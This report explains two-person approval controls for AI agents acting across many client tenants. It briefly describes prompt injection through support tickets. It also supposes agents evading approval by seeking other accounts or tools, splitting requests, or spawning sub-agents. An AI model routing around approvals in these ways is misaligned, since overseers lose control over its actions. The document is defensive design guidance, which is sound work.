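# Two-person approval of AI agent actions that affect several clients or tenants

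## Agents that act for many clients, and why one approval may not be enough

Dual approval means that an action runs only after two different approvers agree to it. Banks have used versions of this rule for more than a century, and computer administrators apply it to commands that can do a lot of damage at once. Companies that run systems for many clients have started to hand some of that work to AI agents, which has again raised the question of when to require dual approval.

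An agent here means an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as administrative commands. A provider is an organisation that operates or administers systems for many clients, such as an IT service company, a software host, a payroll bureau, a payment platform or an advertising agency. A tenant is one client's separate space in the shared system, with its own data, accounts and settings. A cross-tenant action is one proposed action, or one batch of actions, that changes something in more than one tenant.

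### How one account reaches many clients

In delegated administration, a client gives an IT service company access without having to share a password. The client's administrator grants the provider a set of roles inside the client's tenant, such as the right to reset passwords or change mail settings, and the provider assigns its own technicians to those roles. A technician signs in once with a provider account, picks a client from a list and works in that client's settings. Software can hold the same kind of access. A supplier registers an application once, each client's administrator consents to it, and the application can then sign in to every consenting tenant with a credential that the supplier keeps.

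Both arrangements save a lot of labour, and both give a single account access to more clients as the client list grows. A technician with a script, or an agent with a tool, can run one command against every client in turn. Unless somebody builds in a pause, the last client's change goes through before anyone has looked at the first client's change.

It is harder to establish how far agents have moved into this work than the advertising suggests. Kaseya, which sells management software to service providers, announced a line of "digital specialists" in 2026, according to ChannelE2E's *Kaseya Brings Agentic AI Into MSP Service Delivery*. The one already on general sale sorts support tickets by type and urgency and routes them to the right technician. A misrouted ticket can delay work but doesn't change the client's settings. A Kaseya executive told ChannelE2E that the specialists will eventually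 "take autonomous action across the platform". Business of Tech, a news site for service providers, describes agents that already log in to an administration console and modify records with valid credentials. It warns that a client will hold the provider responsible for the outcome regardless of the software vendor's terms. This is commentary, so it shows what people in the trade now worry about but not how common such agents are.

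From here on, this report uses the example of an invented provider with 60 client tenants. Its agent proposes to turn off an old mail sign-in method in 38 of them. The proposal seems sensible because the old method accepts a password alone and cannot ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so anyone with a stolen password can sign in. The change affects 4,120 mailboxes. For 3,908 of them, nothing noticeable happens. The other 212, all in three tenants, stop working when the command runs because an office scanner or an ageing program still uses the old method to sign in.

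### Why many clients are not one large client

A big company might also have 4,120 mailboxes, and its administrators might make the same mistake. But an administrator who makes the change one department at a time hears complaints from colleagues and stops. An agent working through a batch can finish all 38 tenants before the first client has worked out whom to call, and the provider's help desk then gets calls from several organisations about a fault that none of them caused.

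The error is also easy to miss beforehand because settings differ from tenant to tenant. Only 5% of the mailboxes depend on the old method, and they are all in three of the 38 tenants. An approver who checks one tenant at random has about an 8% chance of picking one where anything will break. Spot checks work better at a company with a single set of mail rules.

Within one organisation, a manager can decide that safer mail for everyone justifies disrupting the accounts department for a morning, because those who benefit and those disrupted work for the same employer. No one has that authority across 38 clients, each of which signed its own contract and did not choose to be in a batch with the others. The three clients whose scanners fail do not benefit from the improved security of the other 35.

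Confidentiality limits who could catch the problem. A client's own administrator is most likely to know about the scanner, but the provider cannot show that administrator the full list of tenants without revealing who its other customers are and how they have set up their systems. The administrator can therefore review only their own client's part of the batch, which leaves the full review to the provider's staff, who know each client less well.

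### Two keys, then two signatures

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces the idea of splitting a dangerous power between two people back through banking. One early case is a shipment of gold from London to Paris in 1855, in safes that each had two locks with different keys. According to Pedersen, the railway company kept both keys off the train, one in London and one at the port of Folkestone. Thieves still got the gold, because a railway employee gave the ringleader a wax impression of one key and the ringleader copied the other from an unlocked cupboard. Requiring two administrator accounts likewise gives little protection if one party can get control of both.

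By 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was advising safe-deposit companies to open and close their vaults with two people present. Pedersen notes that the committee was more concerned about liability than theft, because a company wanted to be able to show a court that its staff had not been careless. The committee also complained about attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". Under any two-person rule, one person ends up doing both parts when people are busy and polite.

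Banks call the wider practice segregation of duties. The US deposit insurer's manual, which Pedersen quotes, describes it as requiring two or more people to complete a transaction, so that one can check that another's work is "properly authorized, recorded, and settled". For example, the clerk who approves a payment does not also enter it in the ledger and reconcile the account, because a clerk who did all three could pay a friend and hide it. People who run computer systems call it separation of duties and have written about it since at least 1987.

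The standard modern definitions come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and better known as SP 800-53. Two entries in its access-control family are relevant here.

NIST control AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for the privileged commands or other actions it specifies. NIST also calls this two-person control and says such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". The stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

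AC-5, "separation of duties", applies to roles instead of single commands. An organisation must identify and document which duties should be split between different people, then set up system access to match. NIST's examples include not letting staff who administer access controls also administer audit functions. NIST also notes that violations can span several systems, so a check on one system may miss them. The August 2025 release of the catalogue added three entries and revised one, none of them in the access-control family.

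For the invented provider, AC-3(2) would require two people to approve the command to turn off the old sign-in method before it runs. AC-5 would, among other things, prevent the person who sets the agent's permissions from editing the log of what the agent did. A provider could have either control without the other. With only AC-3(2), one of the two approvers could later rewrite the log, and with only AC-5, a single approver could still send a bad change to 38 clients.

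### A mistake, a hijacking, a crooked colleague

Companies adopt the rule against three failures: an honest mistake, a hijacked account or agent, and a dishonest insider.

NIST's short text mentions only insiders, but the example of the 212 mailboxes is a mistake, and mistakes are probably the problem a provider will meet most often. There is some support for using a second person to catch them. Pedersen describes an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators make the same change separately, and the system keeps it only if the two versions match. The researchers argue that this catches mistakes as well as sabotage. When they asked test users to plant a back door, every user built a different one, so no two matched and the system detected them all. But repeating a colleague's work is much more demanding than reading it and clicking "approve", so the result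 may not apply to the lighter check that most companies use.

An attacker can hijack access by stealing the credential of a person or program. An attacker can also plant instructions in something an agent reads, such as a support ticket, so that the agent carries them out with its own legitimate access. A second approver helps if the attacker controls only one account, or has fooled the agent but not the people who read its request.

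In October 2026, an attacker used a credential belonging to a backup product from ConnectWise, a supplier to service providers, to enter Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office system. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used AI agents to speed up the work. The agents attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants, and some of the group's attacks reached privileged access in under three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The number of tenants actually entered may be far smaller, because an attempted sign-in can fail. *MSPs Scramble to Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes a provider in Yonkers, New York, whose team spent several hours establishing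 that neither it nor its customers were affected.

A two-person rule at those service providers could have done little to stop this attack, because the intruders used the supplier's credential directly and never submitted a request for approval. Dual approval protects an action only if the action can't be run without it.

In *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, Topping (2026) reports that an insider, an engineer, received a 32-month prison sentence for locking the company's administrators out of its network in 2023. The lockout came with a demand for $750,000, and records describe plans to target thousands of computers. If the network had required a second person to approve changes to administrator accounts, the engineer would have needed an accomplice or a colleague who approved the changes without reading them. Two people can still fail together, as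 they did in the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast. Pedersen recounts that two officials with vault keys let the robbers in after the gang had seized members of their families, and the gang stole £26.5 million.

### The Stryker attack and the official advice

The recent push for second approvals in the United States followed an attack on one company, the medical technology maker Stryker. On 11 March 2026, intruders used Stryker's device-management console, Microsoft Intune, to erase employees' devices remotely. Administrators use Intune to control staff computers and phones, and remote wiping is one of its ordinary functions, useful when a laptop is lost.

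Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reports that the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and that some operations with patient-specific implants had to be postponed. The company at first found no sign of malware, but on 23 March it reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although the file could not spread.

The number of erased devices is uncertain. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, reports tens of thousands and says the attackers claimed more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. Paubox's *Stryker Iran-linked attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, reports say*, which draws on the news site BleepingComputer, gives a figure of about 80,000. The lower figures are safer to use because the attackers had reason to exaggerate.

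A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity, urged organisations to tighten their device-management systems. It recommended narrower administrator roles, stronger sign-in, and policies that require a second administrative account to approve sensitive or high-impact changes, such as device wiping. The approval requirement also covers scripts, applications and changes to administrators' own roles. American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings* cites existing guidance from US bank regulators that more than one privileged user must approve certain administrative changes.

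The Stryker attack involved no AI agent and affected only one company's environment. It is relevant to cross-tenant actions because both use a legitimate administrative command that one account can send to thousands of targets. Requiring a second approval would have stopped the wipe only if the attackers could not take over or create another administrator account.

CISA's advice also assumes that the requester is a person, who has presumably thought about the change. The approving administrator is then the second person to consider it. When an agent makes the request, the same setting leaves only one person to check it before it affects clients. At the invented provider, a technician might tell the agent to clean up old sign-in methods and never see its list of 38 tenants. The one colleague who approves the list might reasonably assume that the technician had checked it. Dual approval in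 the strict sense closes this gap by requiring two people to approve the agent's request.

Two-person approval also takes twice as much reviewer attention. Business of Tech argues that once agents work at machine speed, human review becomes either a bottleneck or a rubber stamp, and adding a second reviewer doesn't fix that. This objection is hard to answer if the rule covers everything an agent does, but much weaker if it covers only a handful of actions a week that each affect dozens of clients.

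## Which actions need two approvals, and whose approval counts

Requiring two approvals is practical if it applies to a handful of actions a week, so a provider needs a rule for selecting those actions from everything an agent proposes. The rule assigns each request one of four outcomes: run now, wait for one approver, wait for two, or be refused. The provider must also decide whose approvals count, because the people most affected by a cross-tenant action work for the provider's clients.

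### What the rule takes into account

For a provider, the number of tenants matters most, because a batch can finish before the first client complains.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that books meetings, and can rebook them after an error, with one that emails people outside the company. It adds that a change can become hard to undo once it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a sale. In the running example, one command turns the old sign-in method back on, but the invoices that an office scanner failed to send in the meantime are harder to recover.

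Actions can be ranked roughly from least to most dangerous as reading, writing, deleting, and changing who has access. Access changes rank highest because whoever gains the new rights can use them later for things nobody has reviewed. An agent can also read a client's records and send them somewhere else, so the rule should also depend on how much data leaves the tenant. For payments, it should depend on the amount. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a help page from a business finance service, describes approval rules that start at a sum the company chooses, and a company can stack several of them.

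IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default if nobody has written an approval policy for it. If a familiar kind of action is unusual for that agent, such as opening a system outside its normal work, IMDA recommends asking a person.

IMDA also reports that Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer. Another 30% wait for an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security and permission changes. Dayos was sorting its own tickets, so its percentages are a poor guide for a company with 60 clients. Its scheme would probably bar the agent from making the mail change even in a single tenant, because turning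 off a sign-in method is a security change.

The agent should have no part in deciding whether its action needs two approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, advises that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. The Agentic AI Lens, a set of design recommendations from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, addresses this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It advises against relying on any language model to classify a request if that model reads the same untrusted text as the agent making the request. A support ticket with planted instructions could mislead both models into treating a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's classification as an extra input if fixed logic rechecks it.

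The rule below uses only fixed logic. It stops at the first line that applies, and the number on the right is how many approvals are needed.

```
approvals_needed(request):
    if this kind of action is forbidden:             REFUSE
    if this kind of action has no rule yet:          REFUSE
    if it only reads, and no data leaves the tenant: 0

    reach = number of different tenants in this request
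            and in this agent's other requests
            of the same kind over the past 7 days

    if reach >= the limit for this kind of action:   2
    if it deletes data or grants new rights:         2
    if money or data moved is above its limit:       2
    if it is routine and easy to reverse:            0
    otherwise:                                       1
```

Suppose the invented provider sets the limit for changes to sign-in methods at five tenants. The agent's request isn't forbidden, is covered by a rule, and writes settings, so the first three lines don't apply. It reaches 38 tenants, which is over the limit, so it needs two approvals. Without the line about reach, it would need only one, because it deletes nothing, grants nobody new rights, and moves no money or data.

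### Why the count has to run across requests

An agent may split its work into separate requests without trying to avoid the need for a second approval. Many administrative tools accept one tenant at a time, so the agent might send 38 requests, each covering one tenant and 108 mailboxes on average. Each request on its own needs only one approval. One approver might see the same small, reasonable change 38 times, or several colleagues might each see a few, and nobody would have to consider that the provider was changing most of its clients.

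With a running total, the first four requests still need one approval each, but the fifth brings the total to five tenants and needs two. The system should then combine the remaining 34 near-identical requests into one, so the two approvers don't have to review each separately. If the tenants come up in random order, there is about a 29% chance that the first four include at least one of the three that depend on the old method. The running total therefore can't prevent all harm, but it limits the change to four tenants before a second person has to review it.

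Payment company Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how an administrator can require approval for an action, such as creating a refund, once the number of requests within a set period passes a threshold. The administrator can limit the rule to requests made with keys tagged as an agent's, and can also have Stripe block the action outright. Card-fraud filters also use thresholds over a set period. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* gives the example of rejecting card verifications when seven or more with the same customer email arrive within 15 minutes.

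Both companies count requests or attempts, but a provider needs to count different tenants. Ten corrections to one client's settings and ten requests for ten different clients give the same request count, but only the second group is a cross-tenant action, split into separate requests.

A slow agent can stay under a seven-day limit. At four new tenants a week, it would reach all 38 tenants in ten weeks without needing a second approval. An additional limit of ten tenants over 30 days would require one in the third week. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, so an agent could also stay under a limit by dividing the work. The provider should count a sub-agent's requests towards the total of the agent that created it.

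A limit can also be too tight. An agent at a provider with 60 clients might reset passwords in 20 of them in an ordinary week, so each kind of action needs its own limit. Changes that two people have already approved should not count toward the total. Otherwise, every small correction in the week after a large rollout would need two approvers.

### How AWS and Breeze sort actions

AWS recommends letting read-only operations run without approval and sending low-risk changes to one reviewer. It recommends stricter checks for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. These can mean one reviewer, several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel, so AWS allows for two-person approval but leaves each customer to decide which actions require it under its own risk policy. AWS suggests considering the type of action, the resource affected, and circumstances such as frequency, time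 of day and recent anomalies. A provider would also have to consider the number of tenants an action affects.

Elsewhere in the Lens, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Some run alone, some run while the system notifies an operator, and some wait for approval. The two pages differ on low-risk, reversible changes, which run alone under this one but need a reviewer under the other. Notification is a poor fit for cross-tenant work because the batch may finish before the operator opens the message.

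Breeze's *AI Risk Engine* describes a product that IT service providers use to manage many clients' computers. Read operations and small changes, such as acknowledging an alert, run immediately. Scripts, patches and policy changes wait until an operator approves them, and never run if nobody reviews them. Breeze blocks some actions outright, and no administrator role can unlock them.

Whether Breeze requires approval can depend on circumstances. For example, a restart runs at once during a maintenance window but needs approval outside it. Wider reach doesn't add an approver, though. A script needs one operator's approval whether it runs on one device or on every device at a client. The approval card flags the wider reach, but if the approver is tired or in a hurry and misses the flag, nobody else has to review the action.

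Breeze also shows how often each tool has run over 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days, and it rate-limits each client and each access key. The per-client limit wouldn't slow the agent in the example, because one change at each of 38 clients adds only one to each client's count. The per-key limit might slow the agent, but it wouldn't bring in a second approver.

A provider could combine the two schemes, taking the attention to reach from Breeze and the option of several reviewers from AWS.

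### Two people at the provider, or one at each client

Products differ on whether the requester counts as one of the two approvers. At Mercury, a requester who is also an approver counts towards the total unless the company switches on separation of duties. Stripe treats the requester as one of the two parties, so when an agent requests a refund, only one person has to review it. Strict dual approval needs two approvers besides the agent.

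If both approvers work for the provider, they can see all 38 tenants on the list, and either might notice that the list is too long or the command is wrong. They are also easy to reach, but neither is likely to know about a scanner in a client's back office.

An approver at the client might know. If the provider supplies one approver and each client supplies another, two people approve the change in every tenant, but only the provider's approver sees the whole batch. That person alone would review questions such as whether the help desk could cope with 38 changes in one morning.

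Under Customer Lockbox, a feature of some Microsoft 365 subscriptions, a Microsoft manager and the client must both approve a Microsoft engineer's request to see the client's data to fix a fault. The request names the client, the service and the time needed. After the manager approves it, the client's approver gets an email. If the client refuses or doesn't answer within 12 hours, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. If the client agrees, access lasts at most four hours, and Microsoft logs what the engineer does.

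Customer Lockbox handles an easier case than the invented provider does. Each request concerns one tenant and typically follows a fault the client has reported, so the client has a reason to answer. The client also approves access for a period, without approving each change the engineer will make. Only the client can choose its approvers, but a small client whose sole administrator works for its IT provider may have nobody independent to choose.

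Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a similar control, in which Google's staff need approval from an authorised administrator at the client before they access the client's data. The client can revoke an active approval at any time. Google makes an exception for urgent outages, when it may approve a request automatically and log the approval, but it disables this exception for clients on certain packages with stricter data controls. A provider that wants an emergency exception should define it narrowly, because an agent following planted instructions could describe almost anything as urgent.

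Commvault, which makes backup software, gives client companies some control over the two-person rule. According to Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization for Companies*, if the provider allows clients to opt in, a client's administrator can require a second person's authorisation for seven kinds of deletion and choose who gives it. To leave time to set up approvers, Commvault doesn't enforce the requirement for newly added tenant users during their first seven days, so one person can delete backups alone during that week.

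### Standing consent

The least burdensome arrangement is for the client to agree once, in advance. Delegated administration already works this way, as in Microsoft's granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP).

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that lets administrators with GDAP access manage AI agents across their connected tenants from one console. An administrator can install or block agents in every eligible tenant or in a selected set. Installing an agent in 38 tenants is a cross-tenant action, and the agent can then make changes of its own. The provider should therefore require two approvals for the installation, even where the clients' existing consent allows it.

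Consent given once can cover far more than the client intended. AWS discusses the same problem inside a single company, where a reviewer approves a pattern and later requests matching that pattern run without review. It advises tying each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. For higher-risk operations, it recommends asking again at intervals or not allowing standing approval at all. A client's consent that "the provider may maintain our mail settings" is much too broad by that standard.

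A much better consent would cover turning off the old sign-in method only in mailboxes that have not used it for 90 days. It would have excluded the 212 mailboxes if their scanners and programs had signed in during that time. A program that sends one report a year would still stop working.

A right to opt out makes standing consent more meaningful, but only if the provider tells clients about a change early enough for them to object, and an hour's notice is too short for that.

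### If 33 clients agree, two refuse and three do not answer

Suppose the provider asks all 38 clients about the mail change. By the deadline, 33 have agreed, two have refused and three have not answered. The outcome depends on the rule the provider set beforehand for clients who don't answer.

| Rule | Tenants changed | Tenants left as they are |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two approvers at the provider decide for everyone | 38 | 0 |
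| Standing consent, with a right to opt out | 36 | 2 |
| Each client must agree for its own tenant | 33 | 5 |
| All clients must agree before anything runs | 0 | 38 |

Requiring every client to agree is unworkable. Even if each of the 38 clients independently had a 90% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all of them would is about 2%.

How much damage the other rules prevent depends on how the three clients with old scanners responded, if they did. If two of them refused and the third did not answer, changing only the tenants whose owners agreed breaks nothing, while the opt-out rule breaks mail at one client. If all three are instead among the 33 that agreed, because someone at each clicked "yes" without checking, asking the clients prevents no damage.

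One reason to ask clients for approval is consent, since they own the systems and bear the disruption. Another is their local knowledge, which the provider's approvers can't easily replace.

The stricter rule has considerable drawbacks. If attackers are already using stolen passwords, every day spent waiting for replies leaves mailboxes exposed. The five clients left out keep the weaker sign-in method, though three of them never chose to; the email may have gone to someone on holiday. The provider also has to keep track of two sets of mail settings, which makes another mistake more likely. A small dental practice may have nobody who can judge the question, in which case its approval isn't a real check and could leave the practice with the blame for a decision it didn't understand.

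For this change, requiring two approvers at the provider and giving clients notice and a right to opt out seems a reasonable compromise, because the setting is easy to restore and leaving it alone leaves clients less secure. If sign-in records show which clients still use the old method, the provider can ask those three for an explicit answer without asking the other 35. The provider should treat silence as a refusal if the action would delete a client's data or give someone new access to it.

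Whichever rule applies, the provider's two approvers should decide after the replies are in. They would then be approving a change to 33 or 36 tenants, which differs from the action the agent first proposed.

### What law and official guidance require

European law requires approval by two people in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out as amended in July 2026, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An explanatory passage in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from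 different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system.

The rest of Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in proportion to their risks, without specifying how many people must provide it. It won't apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, until 2 December 2027, because the July amendment postponed the original date of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An agent that changes mail settings for ordinary businesses probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that runs critical infrastructure might.

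Official guidance on agents recommends human approval, but not approval by two people. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that no agent carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. It suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval in addition to the agents' agreement when the stakes are high.

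CISA, which co-wrote the May guidance, assumed in its March advice on device wipes that one person makes the request and another approves it. Under the May guidance, an agent can make the request, and approval from one person is enough if the other agents agree. Those agents are a weak substitute for the second person if they miss the same problems as the first agent. The May guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would keep an agent away from 38 clients' sign-in settings.

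IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and suggests letting users add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. It doesn't say how many people should approve these actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk agent actions, but it doesn't call for two people either.

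None of these texts would require the invented provider to find a second approver for the mail change, but a client might. A bank, for instance, could write its regulators' guidance on second approvals into the contract. The provider would then have to take the bank out of the batch or get two approvals for the whole batch. Getting two approvals is probably less work.

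## How a request passes through two approvals

If none of the 38 clients opts out, the agent's request to turn off the old sign-in method still covers all of them and needs two approvals under the provider's rule. An approval system shows the request to two people and runs it once, after both have agreed. To do this, the system keeps a record of the request and moves the request through a fixed set of states.

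### From proposal to execution

A technician tells the agent to clean up old sign-in methods, and the agent submits a request that gives the command, the 38 tenants and a reason. The agent's account is the requester, and the technician who gave the instruction is the initiator. The approval system applies the provider's rule and notifies the approvers, here a mail engineer and a service manager. If both approve, an executor runs the command. The executor is a component separate from the agent and holds the administrative credentials, so the agent can't run the command itself.

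| State | Who acts next | What the record gains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The approval system | Command, tenants, reason, requester, initiator, time | Receives a request number |
| Pending | Either approver | Whom the system notified, and when | Waits or does unrelated work |
| Approved once | The other approver | Approver's name, notes and time | Keeps waiting |
| Approved twice | The executor | The other approver's name, notes and time | Keeps waiting |
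| Executed | Nobody | Result for each tenant | Reports the result to the initiator |
| Refused | Nobody | Who refused, and why | Stops, and may propose something different |
| Expired | Nobody | Time of expiry | Stops, and tells the initiator |
| Cancelled | Nobody | Who withdrew the request, and why | Stops |
| Failed | The provider's staff | Error for each tenant affected | Reports the error without trying another route |

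With only one approval, the agent can't start on any of the work, not even on 19 of the 38 tenants while it waits for the service manager. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification from the company EMILIA Protocol, requires a system to refuse to act if it receives fewer approvals than the policy calls for. Under the same draft, a denied, expired or already executed request can never change state again. Anyone who still wants the change has to submit a new request, which starts with no approvals.

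Approval and execution need separate records because an approved action can still fail. Stripe sends one message when a reviewer approves an action and another when the action succeeds or fails. A batch can also partly fail. If the mail change succeeds for 31 tenants and returns an error for seven, the executor can retry those seven while the approval is still valid, but it shouldn't repeat the change for the other 31.

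Permissions can also change during the wait, so the executor should check them again before it runs anything. Under the Agent Governance Protocol (*AGP*) from the banking industry body BIAN, the service about to act checks again with the approval system that the agent's authority is still valid. If the provider has withdrawn that authority since the morning, the service rejects the action even though people approved it.

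### What a waiting agent can get wrong

Approval systems often return an error when a request has to wait for approval. Microsoft's Intune answers such automated requests with code 403, the standard web reply for "forbidden", and the label "ApprovalRequired". Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, advises administrators to read that label before replacing certificates or adding permissions. An agent could also mistake the reply for a missing permission and act on it much faster than a person would, perhaps by looking for another account or tool that works.

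The provider can reduce this risk by translating the error into a plain message, such as "submitted, waiting for two approvals, do not retry". Keeping the credentials in the executor is safer because it still works even if the agent ignores the message.

An agent may also submit the same request twice, for instance because the connection dropped before the reply arrived. Intune rejects a new request for an object that already has one pending. BIAN's protocol, described in *Request approval*, lets the requester attach an idempotency key, a label that a server can use to recognise a repeated request. Without such a check, the mail engineer might approve one copy and the service manager the other, leaving each with only one approval.

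The agent doesn't have to keep running during the wait. It can check the request's status at intervals, as Intune allows, or the provider's software can start it again when a message arrives with the outcome, as Stripe's messages allow.

### Intune, AWS and Stripe compared

Three products already offer approvals of this kind. Intune, the device-management console that the Stryker attackers used, can require approval for wiping devices, deploying scripts and apps, and changing administrators' roles. AWS's Multi-party approval protects a short, fixed list of operations concerning access to isolated backups and the root certificates behind payment encryption keys (*What is Multi-party approval?*). Stripe's approvals cover refunds, payouts, subscriptions and other payment matters. None covers a mail sign-in method, so the invented provider would have to build or buy its own system, but it can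 learn from how they work.

| | Intune | AWS | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must agree besides the requester | 1 | At least 2 | 1 |
| What starts the action after approval | The requester confirms it | It starts automatically | It starts automatically |
| Time limit | 3 days | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Notice to approvers | None | Email | Email, for reviewers named individually |

Intune and Stripe both count the requester as one of the two parties, so a provider that wants two people to approve an agent's request has to add a second approval. It can't do this with another Stripe rule, because only one active rule can apply to an action. It could collect the service manager's approval in its own system before submitting the request to Stripe or Intune for the mail engineer to approve. The provider would have to check for itself that the two approvers are different people, since neither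 product would have a record of the approval given elsewhere.

AWS uses a quorum, a required number of approvals from a list of eligible approvers, often written "M of N". According to AWS's *Create an approval team*, a team needs at least three approvers and must require at least two approvals. In a team of five with a threshold of three, the action runs as soon as the third approval arrives. If a technician rather than an agent makes the request, the provider should make sure the technician doesn't also approve it.

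### Who starts the action after approval

In Intune, an administrator who wants a change enters a business justification and submits the request. A member of the approver group opens it, can add notes, and approves or rejects it. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, the original administrator must then return and select "Complete" before an approved change takes effect. This gives the requester a last chance to notice if anything has changed since the request, but an approved change can expire if they don't complete it in time.

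Since June 2026, Intune has applied the same rule to software that signs in with its own credentials. Before that, as Reinhard points out, a script could change protected settings without anyone's approval. The software now sends its change with a justification and gets back an approval code. It waits until a person approves the request in the console, then resends the change with the code. Microsoft doesn't let applications approve requests.

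For an agent, then, "Complete" becomes a second automated message, and no one reviews the request again. A provider could restore the pause by keeping the approval code in its executor until a second person agrees. An administrator can also exempt an application from the rule if a second administrator consents. Reinhard thinks this is often the more realistic option for unattended automation, but an exempt agent could deploy a script with no human approval.

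Another drawback of Intune is that each tenant has its own approval policies, so a change to 38 clients' device settings would produce 38 requests. This is the same splitting problem that the provider's running total is meant to solve.

AWS runs the action automatically once enough approvers agree. It uses the requester's permissions, and it checks those permissions when the request comes in and again when the team approves it, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*. Approvers get no email about the result and have to look it up in the approval portal. For the mail change, the provider should send the result to both approvers, since the mail engineer is most likely to recognise why three clients' scanners have stopped working.

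Stripe also completes the action automatically. An administrator marks a key as belonging to an agent. When the agent uses that key for an action that needs approval, Stripe stops the action and creates the request itself. The agent can't skip the review by failing to ask for it, though it can add a reason afterwards. Stripe's default rules for agents' keys cover refunds, cancelled subscriptions, currency conversions and three kinds of outgoing payment, and an administrator can change or delete them.

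Automatic execution is convenient, but it leaves approvers no time to reconsider. AWS's *Approving and denying just-in-time node access requests* describes a separate service that gives staff temporary access to servers and lets approvers revoke an approval at any time. Being able to revoke would be of little use for the mail change if the executor finished all 38 tenants within a minute of the second approval. A 15-minute delay would give either approver time to cancel, with almost no inconvenience to the provider.

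### Proving who approved

AWS approvers sign in through a company directory, and an administrator of that directory could reset an approver's password and vote in that person's name. In February, AWS began requiring a six-digit code for each vote, which reduces this risk (AWS, 2026). AWS emails the code to the approver's registered address, and the approver has ten minutes and up to three attempts to enter it. An administrator who resets the password would now also need to read the approver's email to cast the vote.

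At an IT service provider, the same few people may administer both the directory and the mailboxes, so an emailed approval code adds little protection. A signing key on the approver's own phone or security device would be better because an administrator can't read it from a mailbox.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies the test that an executor should apply before it acts on several people's approvals. EP-QUORUM is based on signing keys and is a companion to the draft on authorization receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is one company's individual submission and has no standing as a standard, but it is useful here because it describes each check precisely enough for someone to build it.

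In EP-QUORUM, each approver signs a statement that includes a digest of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. The executor first confirms that the approval policy itself makes sense, then applies these checks:

| Check | What would fail it at the invented provider |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | The mail engineer's signature doesn't match the engineer's registered key |
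| Every signature covers the same action | The engineer signed for 35 tenants and the manager for 38 |
| Every approver has an eligible role | A salesperson with a genuine key signs |
| The approvers are different people | The engineer signs twice |
| The keys are different | One phone holds a key registered under two names |
| There are enough approvals | Only the engineer has signed |
| The order is right, if the policy sets one | The manager signs before the engineer |
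| The signatures fall within the time window | The manager signs the next morning |

The executor doesn't run the action if any check fails or if there is anything it can't interpret. It rejects the whole set of signatures if one is invalid, even if enough valid ones remain. The executor must get the policy from a source it trusts, not from whoever submits the approvals. Otherwise, an attacker could submit one signature along with a policy that requires only one.

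The checks on people and keys overlap deliberately. The check for different people only compares names in a directory, and one person could have two names. Comparing the keys catches two names that use the same device, but someone with two names and two devices would still pass. The draft leaves it to whoever registers the approvers to prevent this. It also bars the party that proposed the action from approving it. At the provider, that party is the agent, so the technician who instructed the agent could still sign unless the provider adds its own check.

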